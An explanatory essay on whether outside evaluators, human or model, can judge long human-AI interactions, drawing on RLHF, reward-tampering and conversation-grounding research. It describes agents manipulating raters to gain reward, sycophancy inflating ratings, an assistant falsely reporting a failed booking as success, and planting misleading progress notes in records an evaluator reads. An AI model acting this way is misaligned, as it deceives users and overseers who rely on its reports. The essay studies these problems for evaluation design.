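# Judging long human-AI interactions from the outside: what evaluators who took no part can and cannot assess

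## Why let someone outside the conversation judge it

An outside judge is a person or a model that rates a human-AI interaction without having taken part in it. The alternative is to ask the participant, the person who talked or worked with the AI. Companies collect both kinds of ratings to measure and train their systems. The choice of rater matters most in training, because a system rewarded for good ratings can learn to earn them either by doing better work or by changing the person who gives them.

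### How a rating becomes training

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model that can already write. Developers have it produce several responses to a prompt, and people mark which ones they prefer. Training uses more responses than people can read, so the developers fit a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which ones people would prefer. They then adjust the first model, over many rounds, to make responses with high predicted scores more likely. Companies now use other signals too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness and safety alongside whether users like the answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, that human feedback still plays a central role.

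Ratings have traditionally come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators do not share users' priorities, and at Meta they built a reward model from the heart emojis that users attach to a chatbot's messages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that users' ratings also cost nothing to collect. At the coding company Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe turning users' reactions into reward and shipping a new version of the model as often as every five hours. They expect tasks to grow longer, so that users will rate a complete outcome instead of a single edit, as they do today.

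When the participant is the rater, the reward of the agent (the AI system under judgement) depends on her state of mind. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-part test for when this is a problem. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. In a long conversation, a change in the participant's opinions can easily meet both conditions. The reward an agent can gain by changing its rater instead of doing better work can be called the influence incentive. It doesn't require scheming, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including persuasion if that scored well. As *REALab* (2020) notes, standard theory assumes that an agent cannot influence its own feedback, which is false whenever the agent and the source of its feedback inhabit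 the same world.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which Bob dislikes conspiracy content but would like it if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on its first attempt to convert him, because the original Bob rates it, and gains 100 on each later attempt, because the converted Bob rates those. It breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. If Bob instead rates everything at the end, the converted Bob does all the rating, so the system avoids the initial loss and gains from converting him even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chat models close to this last case, because raters judge a response after reading it.

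Real ratings lean in this direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those with the flattering version rated themselves more in the right afterwards, and they rated its answers about 9% higher for quality. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Neither result proves that the changed opinion caused the better rating, since people may simply enjoy agreement. But the score rises in either case, so the difference hardly matters for training.

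### A shop owner and her second branch

Suppose a woman owns a kitchenware shop and wants to open a second one. For six weeks she works on the plan with an AI agent, which looks for premises, builds cash-flow forecasts, writes to landlords and drafts a loan application. At the start she wants the largest unit she can afford, in a new retail park, because she hopes to sell the business in five years and a higher turnover would raise the price. In the fourth week she changes her mind and wants a small unit two streets from the first shop, which she can run with her current staff. The finished plan is for the small unit. She is pleased with it and gives the agent the highest rating.

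The fourth week could have gone in at least two ways. Perhaps the forecasts showed her that the rent in the retail park would use up her savings, and she reconsidered, which is what good advice is for. Or perhaps the agent could not make the figures for the large unit work, and it kept returning to the risks of expansion and the charm of small shops until she dropped the idea. A small plan is easier to finish, and clients with finished plans give good ratings. Her top marks are sincere in both versions, so no one can tell from them which one happened.

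### Three judges the agent never influenced

The remedy is to have someone the agent had no chance to influence do the rating instead of the user. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, this removes the causal path from the agent's actions through the user's opinions to the reward. The agent may still change the user's opinions, but training no longer rewards it for doing so. Evaluators the agent never influenced can be of quite different kinds, though, with different weaknesses.

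The simplest outside judge is another person. Suppose a retired retailer who advises small businesses reads the file and grades it. The six weeks of conversation haven't changed his tastes, but his grade still depends on them. If he thinks the point of owning a business is growth, he will mark the small plan down, however well it suits her. Han and colleagues make this complaint about annotators, and it applies to any outsider who has to supply his own standard.

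A model can also stand in for a person. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes an extreme version. Whenever a system needs human feedback, it has a small random chance, perhaps 1 in 100,000, of consulting a real person, who is given the relevant context. Otherwise it predicts what that person would have said and acts on the prediction. The person can take a long time over the few cases that reach them, while the system keeps making decisions quickly. The main weakness is that the predictions may be wrong. Some evidence on present models is encouraging. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade conversations for their potential to distort a user's judgement, and more than 95% of its grades fell within one step of a human's, though this is an easy standard to meet on a scale with only four steps.

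A model is also no more independent than the people whose verdicts it learned to predict. Meta's reward model is an outsider only in that it took no part in the conversations, but it was trained on hearts that participants gave mid-conversation. If the chatbot's charm swayed those participants, the reward model's predictions will have the same bias.

The remaining candidate is the shop owner as she would have been if the agent had never influenced her. Carroll and colleagues define an objective that scores each action by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. Everitt and colleagues have the agent predict which standard the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless course, and they suggest this may be a good indication of what "a non-manipulated user wants". Unlike the retired retailer, this judge has the shop owner's own preferences. She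 can also change her mind for her own reasons, which her week-one self cannot do. If the week-one self were the judge, the agent would have reason to hold the shop owner to the retail park permanently, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in.

Nobody can interview this woman, however, so someone has to infer her verdict. That requires a baseline, which could be no AI at all, a spreadsheet and a talk with the bank, or a different AI. Carroll and colleagues assume a policy of doing nothing as their baseline and acknowledge that it is hard to define in practice. A randomised experiment like the one by Cheng and colleagues does supply a comparison group, but it measures the average effect on many people, which is little evidence about any one of them. A worse problem is that if the forecasts did teach the shop owner something, the version of her who never saw them would still want the retail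 park and would rate the better plan lower. Judging by the uninfluenced self gives up any improvement the AI could have made to a person's aims. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, including this one. Each either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI's best option in many settings was to do nothing.

### Changing what the judge wants, changing what the judge believes

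Carroll and colleagues combine everything that affects a person's evaluation (preferences, beliefs, emotions) into a single variable. For outside judging, it helps to separate beliefs from preferences. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species, which leaves them with a false belief. Or it might, without distorting the facts, pressure them into the view that economic need outranks the environment, which leaves them with a value judgement that is not their own.

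Everitt and colleagues formalize the same split in a small grid world where the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. In one variant, the agent can step on a tile that changes the scoring rule so that rocks earn points too. They call this reward function tampering, a term that also covers tampering with the feedback from which the rule is learned. In another variant, the agent can't change the rule but can add fake diamonds to its input, so the correct rule gives points for diamonds that don't exist. This is tampering with the reward function's input.

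When a human judge replaces the scoring rule, his preferences correspond to the rule and his beliefs about what happened correspond to its input. The retired retailer's preferences are well protected from influence, because nobody has spent six weeks learning what moves him in particular. They could still shift if he reads hundreds of pages of fluent argument for small shops, and Carroll and colleagues warn that training on annotators' comparisons can also teach a model to flatter them or to sound authoritative. His beliefs about those six weeks have almost no protection, because they come from whatever record he receives, and the agent wrote a large part of it.

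Moving the judgement outside may even strengthen an agent's incentive to falsify evidence. Everitt and colleagues observe that when an agent and its reward function share a camera, an agent that doctors the picture also blinds itself, which holds it back somewhat. That restraint disappears when the two have separate views. A project file gives an outside evaluator a separate view. The agent can put a misleading progress note in the file without misleading itself, because it does not rely on the note to know how the project stands.

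The participant has blind spots too. In one of the settings Williams and colleagues simulated, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure, so the assistant can falsely report success. An outsider with the tool's log would catch the lie. The participant and the outsider each see some of what happened and infer the rest, which researchers call partial observation, but they miss different parts.

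### What the outsider might receive

Because the retired retailer took no part in the conversation, the agent can't try to influence him, but he also doesn't know most of what the shop owner knows. How much of that he can learn depends on the material he is given.

| Record | What he gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final plan | The small unit, its forecast, the loan application | The retail park and every other option she dropped; whose idea each part was |
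| Transcript | Each message between her and the agent, including those of week four | Visits to the premises, talks with her family or staff, whatever she thought and did not type; most of what the agent did between messages |
| Action log | Searches, files, letters to landlords, steps that failed | Why the agent took each step; whether she knew of it or would have minded |
| Summary | The six weeks in a page or two | Anything its writer dropped; if the agent was the writer, the choice lay with the party under judgement |

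An evaluator who sees only a user's business plan can judge whether it is sound, but not whether it is her own. The transcript helps, but Sharma and colleagues found that a person's authentic values usually aren't visible in transcripts. They also could see only single conversations, and someone who regrets acting on advice may never come back to say so. For these reasons, they mostly rated the potential for harm and left open how often harm followed.

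Combining records helps with some questions. The retired retailer might find in the log that the agent never looked up the rent in the retail park and put a guess into the forecast. He could then check the transcript to see whether the agent told her. If it didn't, he has caught something she could not have known when she gave top marks. But if the rent was accurate and the agent merely dwelt on it, he still has to decide how much emphasis is too much for a woman he has never met.

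## What an outsider misses even with the full transcript

Suppose the retired retailer receives every message that the shop owner and the agent exchanged over the six weeks. The messages weren't written for him, so he may not understand the private shorthand that any pair develops. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1980s, mostly by letting a newcomer listen to a pair at work and counting how often he can tell what they are talking about. The retailer also lacks much of the information he would need because it was never put in a message.

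### How a pair builds its shorthand

Common ground is the knowledge and shorthand that two parties build up and check with each other as they talk. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes this as joint work. The speaker offers a phrase for some object. Her partner either accepts it, usually by letting her go on, or they repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept the result. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) says that both need only believe that the partner has understood well enough for their current purposes. After that, either can use the phrase without explaining it.

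Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a card game in which a director had to get a matcher to put 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces, into the right order. Neither could see the other's cards. She first described one figure as someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot way above the other. He asked whether it had a diamond on the right, on a slant. She said it did, and he found the card. This took 54 words and six turns. In the third round she called the figure "the person climbing the stairs", and the exchange took 11 words. By the sixth round it was "stair climber", and the exchange took four words.

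An onlooker can follow all this, but he can't ask about the diamond. If he doesn't understand the stairs, he has to hope that the matcher asks something useful, and the pair moves on once the matcher has the right card. The retailer judging the shop owner's conversation with the agent has a further handicap. By the third week, the shop owner and the agent might say "the careful version" when they mean the forecast that assumes a poor Christmas. They have explained such terms to each other well enough to write a business plan together, but they never checked whether they had said enough for the retailer to grade the plan and the agent's part in it.

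### People who heard every word

In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark compared how well participants and onlookers understand a conversation. Directors and matchers played the card game, and overhearers, who heard every word but could not speak to the pair, tried to pick out the same cards. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The matchers were nearly perfect, while the overhearers got about 80% of the cards right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Another group, who listened to the recordings only from the third round on, got 68 to 73% right.

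Lack of time does not seem to explain this. Some overhearers could stop and start the tape as often as they liked, but Catchpole (2006) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Interaction in dialogue*, that this did not appear to help them. In percentage points, most of the latecomers' shortfall came from missing the first two rounds. The smaller remainder came from being unable to speak in the conversation, which put people at a disadvantage even when they had heard all of it.

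Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark varied how an onlooker was present. Each director played six rounds with one partner and then six with a second. The second partner had spent those first six rounds in one of four places. Eight groups of three students took part in each arrangement.

| Where the second partner had been | Time for his first round | Director's words per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent at the director's table, seeing her figures | 70 seconds | 15 |
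| In the next room, seeing and hearing the same by video | 128 seconds | 23 |
| In the same room, hearing everything, figures out of sight | 217 seconds | 46 |
| In another room, busy with an unrelated task | 196 seconds | 30 |

The people watching by video had the same information as the people at the table, yet their first round took nearly twice as long. This is only weak evidence that they had understood less, since the director knew where her new partner had been and may have explained more because she was unsure what he had picked up. The third row is ambiguous in the same way, but it is more worrying for anyone who works from a transcript. Those partners had heard the whole conversation without seeing what it was about, and they were no faster than partners who had heard nothing. The retailer would be in much the same position if he got the messages without the spreadsheets and floor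 plans they discuss.

### How much a newcomer can still work out

In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders can understand a pair's shorthand. They used typed chats, which are closer than tape recordings to what an outside judge would read. The chats came from earlier games in which groups of two to six people described the same 12 tangrams over six rounds. Sixty newcomers each read 60 short transcripts in random order. Each transcript covered one picture in either the first or the last round, and the newcomer had to pick that picture out of all 12. They were right 62% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing, but did less well than the original partners. Another 60 people, who read chats from games where the matchers had either very rich or very limited means of replying, also did far better than chance.

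Last-round descriptions were somewhat harder than first-round ones in the second of these tests, and not clearly harder in the first. Which picture was being described mattered more than the round. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggests why newcomers cope so well: the more a description resembled those from other games, the more often they got it right. Pairs shorten their phrases, but what they keep usually still fits the object. "Stair climber", for example, describes a figure that looks like someone climbing stairs. An outsider could probably also guess what "the careful version" of a forecast is, but would find it harder if the shop owner had named that version after the cousin who suggested it.

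Boyce and colleagues then tested the effect of order. They hand-picked ten games whose shorthand looked especially private, and 196 new people each read all 72 descriptions from one game. Half the people read them in the original order and half in shuffled order. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers per wrong one) by 2.2. Being one of the original partners multiplied the odds by a further 4.35. With these ratios, if 60% of the shuffled-order readers identified a picture, about 77% of the people reading in order would identify it, as would about 94% of the original partners.

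The advantage of reading in order seemed to shrink in later rounds, while the advantage of having taken part did not. Boyce and colleagues warn that the original players may have put in more time and effort, so the second ratio could overstate what participation contributes. The researchers also used only one set of pictures. Even in games chosen for their obscurity, newcomers still identified most of the pictures.

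Catchpole's own experiment supports this. In it, 72 students listened to recorded descriptions of tangrams and picked each figure from a display of 20. They identified 64% of the figures from a pair's first description, 54% from the second and 47% from the eighth, even though the eighth descriptions averaged under seven words and the students had heard none of the pair's earlier attempts. Other speakers had described the same figures to a partner who was not allowed to reply. Their eighth descriptions were almost 18 words long, but the students identified only 32% of the figures from them. Catchpole suggests that a phrase which one partner has had to understand, and has often amended, is more likely to make sense to other people too. If so, outsiders benefit from the partners' checking even though they cannot take part in it.

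Wang and colleagues also tested models as overhearers, giving seven vision-language models the transcripts of ten pairs who had matched photographs of dogs and baskets without error. The best average score in any round was 76.5%, and the models did not consistently improve as they read more rounds from the same pair. When GPT-4o received all four rounds at once, its accuracy from the second round on fell by 14 to 26 percentage points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's models would judge. The test is worth repeating on current models, because a judge of long conversations is of little use if it gets no better, or gets worse, as it reads more of the conversation.

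### From picture cards to a business plan

These percentages don't carry over to six weeks of business planning. An overhearer in a card game only has to work out which of the dozen or so objects in front of him a phrase refers to. The retailer could understand every phrase in the file and still not know whether the small unit was a good idea. Boyce and colleagues also told their readers after each choice whether it was right, and the readers improved with practice, but the retailer will get no such feedback. The conversations were also short. The average times that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark report add up to about 20 minutes for all 12 rounds, and the pairs whose transcripts Wang and colleagues used worked for an hour.

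Some studies used material closer to ordinary talk, though not over longer periods. In a 1982 experiment by Kraut and colleagues, people heard the plot of a film and then retold it, and participants in the conversation did better than overhearers. Catchpole, who reviews the experiment, has doubts about other parts of its design. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 people recalled 60 conversations after a brief delay, and overhearers remembered significantly less than participants. Participants also did better in the card games, so their advantage probably doesn't depend on tangrams. The size of the gap after several weeks is unknown.

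An outsider might miss less when one of the partners is an AI. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi, who found that models then did not shorten their phrases over repeated turns as people do. If current agents still spell everything out, their half of a transcript should be fairly easy for an outsider to read, though the shop owner's half will still be full of abbreviations.

### What never reached the transcript

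The overhearers in most of these experiments had everything that mattered to the task except the chance to speak, but the retailer lacks more than that. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, point out that people who annotate or evaluate recorded dialogues are overhearers too, and that a transcript holds only limited evidence of what the speakers intended or understood. In a small pilot, they showed three people 90 moments from a game in which one player rebuilds a clip-art scene from another's instructions, and asked whether they would request clarification at each one. The original player had done so in half of the cases, while the three would have done so in between 36% and 85%, depending on the person. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scored 0.10 among themselves and 0.02 with the original player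 counted as a fourth.

The low agreement suggests that a reader probably can't tell from the transcript when a participant was confused, though it doesn't prove that the three misread the situation, because some people ask more questions than others. Much of what the retailer would need to know about the shop owner is even harder to recover, because unlike confusion, it doesn't arise in the conversation.

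She has aims and a history that she never typed. Perhaps she has begun to think that her daughter could take over the business one day, but has not yet told her daughter or the agent. A small shop close to the first would suit that aim well, and the resale price would hardly matter. The retailer knows only that in week one she wanted to sell in five years, so he will look for a plan that raises the price and conclude that she ended up with the wrong one.

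Events between sessions can also mislead the retailer about the agent. Say week three ends with the agent's warnings about the cost of expansion. She then drives to the retail park on a wet Tuesday, counts eleven customers in an hour and decides against it. She opens week four by announcing that she wants the small unit, and sees no need to mention the trip. The warnings are the only cause the retailer can find, so it looks to him as if the agent talked her out of the retail park. He could just as easily make the opposite mistake and overlook the agent's influence, if she mentioned the trip but not that she had already given up on the retail park before she went.

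The transcript also doesn't show what she did with the advice. The agent suggested asking the landlord for a break clause, which would let her end the lease early, and she replied that this was an excellent idea. She may have got the clause, or she may have forgotten about it by the time she rang him. The retailer can also credit the agent with other people's work. If her accountant found a serious error in the cash-flow forecast and she corrected it in her own copy, the finished plan contains a sound forecast, but the transcript doesn't mention the accountant.

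Changes in her standards are harder to spot, because she may not notice them herself. People often find out what they want from a piece of work by seeing drafts of it. In week two she sent a forecast back because some figures were a few pounds out. Later she saw how much the result depended on a guess about December sales, so she stopped caring about the pounds and wanted to know how bad a December the shop could survive. Her messages contain both standards, but she never wrote that one had replaced the other. If the retailer judges by her early complaints, he will mark the last forecast down for its round numbers, and if he judges by her later standard, he will wonder why the agent spent two days on trivial corrections.

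### What more reading would fix

Reading more would solve some of the retailer's problems. He could trace "the careful version" back to the message where she and the agent agreed on it, or find the spending limit that she mentioned once in the first week. Results from Schober and Clark and from Boyce and colleagues suggest that he should start at the beginning and read in order, instead of sampling the final week. He can also look up whatever he has forgotten, so an overhearer's poorer memory should matter less to him than to someone who heard the conversation once. The main obstacle is time, since the log of a long project can be far longer than anyone will read.

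The evaluator cannot learn about the daughter, the accountant or the wet Tuesday from the transcript. The shop owner could tell him about them if he could ask her and she were willing to answer. What she complained about and what she let pass might lead a careful reader to guess that her standards had changed, but he could not be sure. Even she won't know whether the plan was any good until the shop has been open for a year or two.

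Facts that nobody typed can mislead an evaluator more than the shorthand does, because nothing in the transcript shows that they are missing. When the retailer meets a phrase he doesn't understand, he knows he has missed something. But if the file never mentions the daughter, it will look complete to him. He will probably rely on his own idea of why people own shops, and he will have no reason to doubt it.

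The agent did not know about the daughter or the trip to the retail park either. Apart from its own searches, it worked from the same messages and files that he is reading. So he can judge fairly well whether it did well with what she had told it, including whether it asked why she had changed her mind before it rewrote the plan, but he is much less able to judge whether the small unit was right for her.

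## How closely outside ratings match the participants' own

The retired retailer lacks much of what the shop owner knows, but he might still give the plan the same grade she would. Researchers can measure how often outside ratings match participants' own by comparing the two for the same conversations. Several groups have done this with chatbots, voice assistants and search assistants, though rarely with conversations longer than half an hour.

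It is easy to confuse the reliability of outside ratings with their validity. Ratings are reliable if judges agree with one another, and valid if they measure what the researcher meant to measure. Most of these studies use the participant's own rating as the standard for validity, whether or not it should be.

### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose the retailer and a banker each grade the same three conversations from 1 to 5. The retailer gives 1, 2 and 3, and the banker gives 3, 4 and 5. Their grades have a correlation of 1, the highest possible value on a scale from −1 to 1, because correlation measures only whether the two sets of grades rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the grades themselves and Spearman's uses their ranks, but the banker's extra two points per conversation change neither.

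The banker's generosity counts as disagreement in two other statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC). Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The two grades for each conversation differ by 2, so the actual disagreement, measured as the average squared difference, is 4. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference across all possible pairs of the six grades, regardless of conversation, which is also 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4, or 0. The ICC is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between conversations rather than from differences between judges or chance. In its simplest form, it is also 0 here.

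None of these figures establishes that the outside ratings are valid. If the three participants had graded their own conversations 5, 3 and 1, the retailer and the banker would still have agreed on a ranking, but it would have been the reverse of the order given by the participants' grades.

### Outsiders who agree with one another

For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers imagined being the person looking for a film and rated 18 qualities, such as accuracy, trust and rapport. After dropping seven careless workers, the researchers had 1,053 completed forms from 117 people, which is about five forms per conversation.

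A single worker's satisfaction grade had a reliability of 0.30, meaning that 30% of the variation in grades came from differences between conversations. Averaging about five grades divides the other 70% by about five, which raises the reliability to 0.69. The averaged grades were equally reliable for accuracy, but less reliable for rapport (0.47) and humanness (0.41).

By a standard result in test theory, a grade cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. The workers' average grades could therefore correlate with the film seekers' own at no more than 0.83 for satisfaction and 0.64 for humanness. The actual correlations are unknown, because Müller and colleagues tested only whether outsiders agreed with one another. Both speakers in every conversation were human, so these figures may not apply to conversations with an AI.

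The simplest ICC, which was 0 for the retailer and the banker, was also 0 for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute this to some workers rating more strictly than others. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because such differences also lower Krippendorff's alpha, which still reached 0.28 for satisfaction. The zeros may instead come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

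Thirteen of the 18 qualities the workers rated fell into three groups, and ratings within each group rose and fell together. The most closely correlated group combined satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use the service and to buy. Müller and colleagues conclude that the workers formed one overall impression that influenced most of their answers, which psychologists call a halo effect. The other five qualities, including humanness and rapport, had the least reliable ratings. Random error weakens correlations, so these qualities may look distinct partly because their ratings were so noisy.

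Participants' own ratings, like those of outsiders, largely reflect a single overall impression. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, asked people to rate chatbots they had just talked to. How much they liked the conversation correlated at 0.74 with how empathetic they found the chatbot, and at 0.80 with how engaging they found it. A long questionnaire may therefore yield little more information than two or three questions.

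### More agreement without more validity

An experiment on search assistants shows how much the reliability and validity of ratings can differ. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 people put their own questions to an assistant that was really another person with a search engine. The users graded each reply and the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, working in threes, then graded the conversations from the user's point of view.

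At first, the outsiders agreed with one another on whole conversations slightly less than expected by chance, with a score of −0.13. Where they disagreed, they reconsidered their grades alone, then looked at one another's, and finally met to discuss them. After that, their agreement score was 0.96, but the share of conversations in which their combined grade matched the user's had risen only from 33% to 35%. Chu and colleagues also checked whether the outsiders ranked pairs of conversations by the same user in the same order as the user had. They did so for 71% of the pairs both before and after the discussion.

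Users also often agreed with the outsider in the minority. When two outsiders gave a whole conversation the same grade and the third gave a different one, the user's grade matched the pair's in 48% of cases, the dissenter's in 37% and neither in 15%. Part of this came from confusion between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". But even when Chu and colleagues reduced the scale to satisfied or not, the user agreed with the dissenter 36% of the time. When all three outsiders agreed on this two-point scale, the user gave the same grade in 91% of cases, though that figure would be easier to reach if a large majority of users were satisfied.

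Outsiders can also agree on how satisfying a conversation was even when their ratings don't show whether the AI did its job. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated 150 conversations in which simulated users asked AI agents to complete tasks. The raters agreed well (alpha = 0.79), but about 57% of the tasks failed, and the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15. Because the users were simulated, there was no participant whose satisfaction the raters could have misjudged. Their ratings may well have been a valid measure of how pleasant the agents were.

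### Outsiders and participants rate the same chatbots

The most direct comparison for chatbots before 2025 was Svikhnushina and Pu's *Online vs Offline* (2024). They started with 1,920 short conversations in which people had role-played an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the conversation. Three outsiders read each conversation and answered the same questions. Agreement among the outsiders (alpha) ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. The correlation between outsiders' and participants' ratings of a conversation was 0.32.

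The match was much closer when Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each chatbot. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.97, although there were only a few averages to compare, and the rank correlation was lower, at 0.61. Errors about individual conversations partly cancel out in an average. A company could therefore use outside ratings to pick the better of two very different chatbots, but it could not rely on them to judge which of two conversations with the same chatbot went better, which is the kind of judgement training depends on. The outsiders' ratings also clearly separated only one of the four chatbots from the rest, while the participants' ratings showed finer differences.

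Other early work measured the two viewpoints separately but did not compare them conversation by conversation. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, collected 1,015 interactions on tasks such as crosswords and summaries. For crosswords, they asked users how helpful the model had been and separately checked the answers, which can show when users overrate the help they got. They found that the model that did worst in tests without a user could match or beat the others when people worked with it.

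Cho, Gowda and colleagues (2024), in *BOTEVAL*, report an earlier experiment on chatbots that try to steer rude commenters towards respectful discussion. Participants who played the commenter gave the chatbot more credit for making them cooperative than bystanders who read the finished exchange did. The bystanders answered reworded questions, which may account for some of the gap. Either group could be wrong about how much the chatbot had changed the participants. Bystanders could not see a change of mind that a participant did not type, and participants may have wanted to seem reasonable.

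Outsiders sometimes rate conversations higher than participants do, though. Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the two ratings differed by at least two points, and in 29 of them the user had given the lower rating. Because the error doesn't always go in one direction, a researcher can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a constant.

Numaya and colleagues made the same comparison with more recent models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The conversations were about 20 messages long and covered either an emotional experience or a factual topic such as pianos. Three outsiders rated 96 of the conversations, imagining themselves as the users. The table gives the correlation between the participant's rating of each quality and the outsiders' average rating.

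| Quality | Emotional conversations | Factual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of the chatbot's style to the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | not rated |
| Engagingness | not rated | 0.14 |

With about 50 conversations of each kind, only the 0.35 is clearly above zero. The figures for consistency are hard to interpret because nearly all participants rated it highly, which leaves little variation to predict. Style is a better test, since participants' ratings of it varied widely and were closely related to how much they liked the conversation. In one example, the chatbot opened with "Ah, taxes!" to a user who wrote rather formally but gradually became more casual. The outsiders gave the pair 4.33 out of 5 for similarity, but the user gave 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outsiders noticed how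 alike the two sounded by the end, while the user noticed having had to adapt.

Outsiders' ratings may also match participants' liking more closely when the outsiders do not try to imagine what the user liked. In the factual conversations, outsiders' ratings of consistency correlated at 0.47 with participants' liking, while their ratings of liking correlated at 0.35. This is one of many correlations in a small sample, so the result needs to be replicated.

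### Model judges

Researchers often use models in place of outside human raters, and the models match those raters fairly well. In *GAUGE*, the satisfaction ratings of two recent models correlated with those of the three people at about 0.85 and 0.83. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the one a user would find more satisfying, or called a tie. The two people agreed with each other 47% of the time, while a model agreed with a person 59% of the time. The people called many more ties than the models did, which may partly explain the difference.

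Results are mixed on how well models match participants' own ratings, which is a different test from matching outside raters. Svikhnushina and Pu found that GPT-4's ratings, produced with detailed instructions, had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.32 for human outsiders. Later studies with other material report lower figures. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations in which office workers rated an AI's empathy after each of its replies. A model's estimates of those ratings, covering most of the conversations, had an average correlation of 0.37 with the workers' actual ratings. The lower figure is not evidence that models got worse between 2024 and 2025, because the questions and participants differed, and the first study used older chatbots whose failures were probably easier to spot.

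### One reply or the whole conversation

Judging a long interaction usually means rating all of it, which may be harder than rating one reply. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a study of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, has the largest gap between the two tasks. Eight users worked through 30 set goals. For half of the goals they rated each response by itself, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far. Three outsiders then rated the first half in the same way, and three others rated the second. The outsiders' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.76 for single responses and 0.32 for the interaction so far.

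The amount of conversation may not be the only cause of the drop, because the two groups of outsiders followed different rating schemes. Those who rated single responses had a definition for each point on the scale, could see the full conversation, and were told to use the user's later reactions, such as frustration or a repeated request, as evidence. Those who rated the interaction so far had to keep a running judgement and decide where one request ended and the next began, and they barely agreed on where those boundaries were.

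The outsiders' ratings of the interaction so far were also far less reliable, correlating with one another at only 0.20, compared with 0.94 for their ratings of single responses. A standard correction for this unreliability would raise the 0.32 to about 0.49 and leave the 0.76 almost unchanged. By that rough estimate, disagreement among the outsiders explains about a third of the gap. Bodigutla and colleagues took the result as a reason to rate responses individually.

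Chu and colleagues avoided the confound by having the same outsiders grade replies and whole conversations with the same five grades. The outsiders' initial grades matched the user's for 39% of replies and 33% of conversations. When the researchers merged the two highest grades, agreement rose to 68% and 62%. As in the Alexa study, agreement was lower for whole conversations, but the gap was much smaller, perhaps because the conversations averaged only about eight messages.

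Their data also indicate that the outsiders went wrong mainly because they did not know what the user thought of each reply. The researchers took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tried to identify the satisfactory one from the grades given to individual replies. Comparing the median grades gave the right answer 86% of the time with the user's own grades, but only 65% of the time with the outsiders' grades. More elaborate formulas raised the second figure to 70%. Turning accurate reply grades into an overall verdict is therefore fairly easy, at least in short conversations.

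Combining judgments of individual replies into an overall rating may also become harder in longer conversations. Suh and colleagues found that a single poor reply could substantially lower a user's rating of the whole conversation. An outsider who misses that reply, or thinks it trivial, will get the overall rating wrong even if he judges everything else correctly. Numaya and colleagues suspect that their outsiders disagreed partly because they paid attention to different parts of the 20 messages.

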